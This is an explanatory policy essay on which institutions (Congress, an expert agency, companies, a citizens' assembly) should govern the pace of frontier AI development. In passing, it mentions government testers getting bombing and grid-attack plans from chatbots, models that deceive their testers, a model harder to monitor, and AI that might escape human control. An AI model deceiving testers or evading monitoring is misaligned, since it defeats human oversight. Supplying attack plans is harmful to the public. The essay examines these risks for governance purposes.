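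*Congress moves at tech pace* offers a counterexample to the usual complaint that Congress is too slow. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluation of frontier models, seven weeks after releasing a draft. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and this one has not become law. Congress can also pass large laws quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it approved more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief about a week after senators introduced the bill, but by then the pandemic had already arrived. People who fear that the first serious AI failure could be irreversible need Congress to act that fast before a disaster, which it rarely does.

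Money is a harder problem than speed. Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, writes in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that legislators in both parties habitually give in to the technology industry. She says they are swayed by its donations, its access and its warnings that rules will weaken the economy and national security, and she expects companies to court the Democrats who won in November. Members might be more willing to resist the industry after several candidates backed by AI money lost. Lobbyists need a majority in each chamber to pass a bill but may need only a few well-placed members to stop one, so their influence favors leaving things as they are.

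Congress also depends on the companies for facts. On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs from its cybersecurity incidents. Three weeks later, the company pointed him to a conference presentation, its own blog post and outside reviews. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, he called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. In a September 9 letter, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had released Astra after acknowledging that it would be harder for people to monitor. A subpoena could force a company to hand over such records, but congressional staff would still need to be able to understand them.

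### What experts can settle

One answer is for Congress to set the goals and let specialists do the testing. In testimony to Congress in May 2023, Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic, both called for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*).

Specialists can answer many factual questions about a model. Kornbluh reports that in November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers. Four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave them usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. The public learned this without any company having to disclose it. An agency could also measure how often a model deceives its testers, or whether a company's safeguards stop it.

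Deciding whether the danger from an AI model is worth accepting requires a value judgment as well as an estimate of the risk. Suppose an agency estimates that releasing a model would save 500 lives a year through better diagnosis, but would create a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people. Attacks would kill an average of 100 people a year (100,000 ÷ 1,000), so the release would save a net 400 lives a year on average. Someone who thinks governments should avoid mass death above all could still oppose the release, while someone whose child needs the diagnosis could insist on it. A scientist might correct the 1-in-1,000 estimate, but has no special authority to decide which of these people is right.

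Expert agencies sometimes decide how much risk the public should accept. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers can calculate whether a plant meets that goal, but choosing 0.1% instead of 1% was a value judgment. AI bills leave a similar judgment open. Tech Policy Press' *Congress should pass AI law to reassure the public* reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI, the federal testing center, $100 million a year and aims for an "acceptable" level of risk. If Congress doesn't define what is acceptable, the agency or the companies will make that decision.

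Even the technical half of the job is hard. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner column, says Congress can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don’t exist yet." It argues instead for the Obernolte–Trahan approach, in which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Competing verifiers might invent better tests than one government office would, but Karpf's question about who pays them would matter even more.

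In an essay published by his office, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that CAISI identify the industry's best safety practices and keep raising the standard as companies improve. Companies that met the standard would get protection from liability under state law. The standard would adapt faster than a fixed rule, but it compares companies with one another, and an industry's best practice can still be inadequate. For example, if no company knew how to contain a new kind of model, the one with the best method would still qualify for protection.

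An agency also needs protection from politicians. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, and Kornbluh notes that the government has renamed the center twice. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* accepts that much of the expertise is inside the companies and should inform the rules, but argues that firms that benefit from weak oversight can't write their own standards. An agency could draw on the companies' expertise and still write the standards itself if it had its own budget, competitive salaries and leaders whom the president could not easily fire.

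### An assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would mirror the diversity of humanity and be independent of frontier AI companies and national governments.

Organizers of such assemblies usually send invitations at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and other traits. This is harder to do for the whole world because there is no complete list of its residents. In 2021 the organizers of a global assembly on climate change picked 100 points on a map at random, with crowded places more likely to be chosen, and asked local groups to recruit people nearby. An AI assembly with 100 seats divided by population would have about 4 American, 17 Chinese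 and 18 Indian members.

Landemore and Tang want the assembly to help rivals trust one another. They see a race between companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the companies. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, in which hunters who stay together bring down a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave settles for a hare.

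Landemore and Tang say that rivals in that position need a way to verify that others are complying and a witness whom everyone believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but they make poor witnesses if the companies engage them and define the risk limits they apply. If METR certified that OpenAI had waited 90 days before using a new model for research, officials in Beijing might suspect one American organization of covering for another. They would have less reason to suspect an assembly in which Americans held four of the hundred seats. In an assurance game, pacing becomes the better choice once each rival is confident enough that the others are complying.

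The assembly could make a true report more believable, but it couldn't find a hidden data center, so its value would depend on the quality of the inspections. Its independence would also be hard to establish. American officials would wonder whether the 17 Chinese members could safely contradict their government, and Chinese officials might wonder who had trained the experts. The idea is therefore more promising for reassuring the public and competing companies than for reassuring the two countries' militaries.

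It would also take time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore suggests starting with something faster and improving it in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and never do. Models combine the answers into a draft statement of principles within months, showing where regions disagree.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI programs moderating.
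3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the draft.

Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, its answers were less biased than those of a model that followed Anthropic's own principles. In 2022, Meta convened nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Both companies chose the question and decided what to do with the results, and neither asked participants how fast it should build AI. Landemore designs assemblies and advised OpenAI on an earlier public-input program, so she knows the field well but has a stake in its growth.

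### Authority, secrecy and manipulation

Nobody votes for the members of an assembly, so a company or a country could ask why it should obey them. Landemore concedes that early versions of her plan would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. She does not expect the result to be legally binding, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. The Declaration shows how an unenforceable text can matter, but its slow progress is discouraging for anyone who wants to pace models that improve every few months.

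An assembly has more force when an elected government promises to act on its advice. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The results of France's climate convention were more mixed. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, more than 60% of them are now in policy. But President Emmanuel Macron rejected some proposals after promising to pass them on "without filter," and members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

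Small size is also a weakness, because a group that makes up 1% of humanity might get only one of 100 seats, or none. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could let tens of thousands of people take part by summarizing many small discussions at once. Participants would have to trust the summary, however.

Secrecy is a problem for any public body that deals with frontier AI, because the most important evidence might be a trade secret or a method of attack that nobody should publish. But an assembly may not need such details. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that members could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, then review afterward whether the officials had acted legitimately. For instance, members could decide without seeing any code that the government may halt a training run for 30 days without a public explanation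 but must give one to extend the halt. This also answers much of the worry that an assembly would be too slow, since members deliberate before the emergency.

Landemore seems more worried about manipulation than about the other objections. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A model that summarized the world's opinions could push them toward the values in its own answers. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) raises the broader concern that citizens are coming to read, deliberate and decide through AI. If so, AI companies could influence an assembly even if it had never used their software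 for its meetings.

Landemore would have several models work together so that their disagreements were recorded, and would then let people check the results. She also wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own a process they started. Choosing members by lot also helps, because lobbyists can't cultivate them until their names are known, but it helps much less after that. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a vote to slow it down could cost its shareholders billions, and a hundred ordinary people would need serious protection from bribes and threats. Whoever picks the witnesses would also have great influence, though the Cambridge review board reduced that risk by hearing scientists argue both sides.

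The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and deliberation. It favors studying enduring publics, the large groups of citizens who keep shaping political behavior over time. This criticism matters most when a decision may need to be reversed, because an assembly that disbands after reporting can't notice that it was wrong. A body deciding the pace of AI would therefore need to meet again, perhaps with new members each year.

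| Candidate | Consent | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | None from the public | Best | Hours or days | Poor | Can stop at once, but pay for it |
| President | National vote, rarely about AI | Good on rivals, limited on models | Hours or days | Depends on the person | Easy, for good rules too |
| Congress | Strongest | Weak without subpoenas and expert staff | Usually months or years | Mixed | Slow, unless laws expire |
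| Expert agency | Indirect, through Congress | Good if companies must share evidence | Weeks or months | Depends on funding and leadership | Good for technical errors |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Representative but unelected | Depends on witnesses | Months | Good if the organizers are neutral | Poor unless it meets again |

No candidate does well on every test, but their weaknesses differ, so it makes sense to divide the decision among them. Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and an assembly could advise it. An agency is better at judging whether a particular model exceeds that risk, and a president is better at acting in an emergency. Companies would supply the evidence and remain free to be more cautious than the law requires.

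### Deciding for people elsewhere

All of these American institutions lack the consent of most people their decisions could affect. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. They can't vote for Congress or the president, but they would die too if an American company built an AI that killed everyone. Landemore writes that the question of what AI is for "cannot be answered in Washington or Beijing alone," and *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes a global assembly for similar reasons.

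Some political philosophers think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied strictly, this would make ordinary government impossible. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil pay more, but hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should vote on its decisions. A more modest principle is that a country shouldn't expose foreigners to a serious risk of death without their agreement. That would cover an AI model that might escape human control, but not one that might only put foreign accountants out of work.

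The modest principle favors caution, because going ahead would impose a danger on people who never accepted it, while waiting would mostly withhold a benefit they didn't have before. But this difference may mean little to someone in a poor country who dies of a disease that faster research would have cured. Foreigners would also disagree among themselves. Landemore expects a consultation to find more support for privacy and precaution in the West, and more interest in development and control over data in Africa and India. So a world assembly might not vote for the pause that many of its American supporters expect.

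Americans can't avoid making some decisions for people in other countries, because the companies are in the United States and no world body has authority over them. Americans have a better claim to slow their own companies without asking the world than to take risks on its behalf. For anything that could do irreversible harm abroad, the U.S. government could at least share its test results and give other governments a chance to object before a company proceeds. This would fall well short of consent, but it would give foreigners more say than they have now.

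### Is not deciding a choice for speed?

Austin argues that financial and political incentives all push toward acceleration, so companies speed up when no one else decides. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, adds that without a law, developers lack clear obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction. On this view, a Congress that fails to vote is choosing acceleration without taking responsibility for it.

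Defenders of a free market can reply that people in a free country don't need permission to build something, and that Congress did not choose spreadsheets by passing no law on them. This argument is fair for products whose risks fall mainly on their buyers. It is much less convincing when legislators have heard warnings of danger to everyone, have the power to respond, and let the work continue.

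But whether inaction favors speed depends on the default set by law. A company can't sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can sell a new AI model without any government action. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse the default for AI, so a department that never got organized would leave the pause in force. The default may therefore matter more than most of the individual decisions that follow, and Congress is choosing speed when it leaves the current one in place, even if none of its members think of it that way.

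Waiting can still be reasonable if a legislature uses the time to learn. Congress could put off a decision on the pace of AI development until June while requiring companies to report incidents, let government testers examine unreleased models, and protect employees who speak to outside evaluators. It would have better evidence in June than it has now. If it waits without these requirements, the companies will have newer models by then, and Congress will still depend on them to explain what those models can do.
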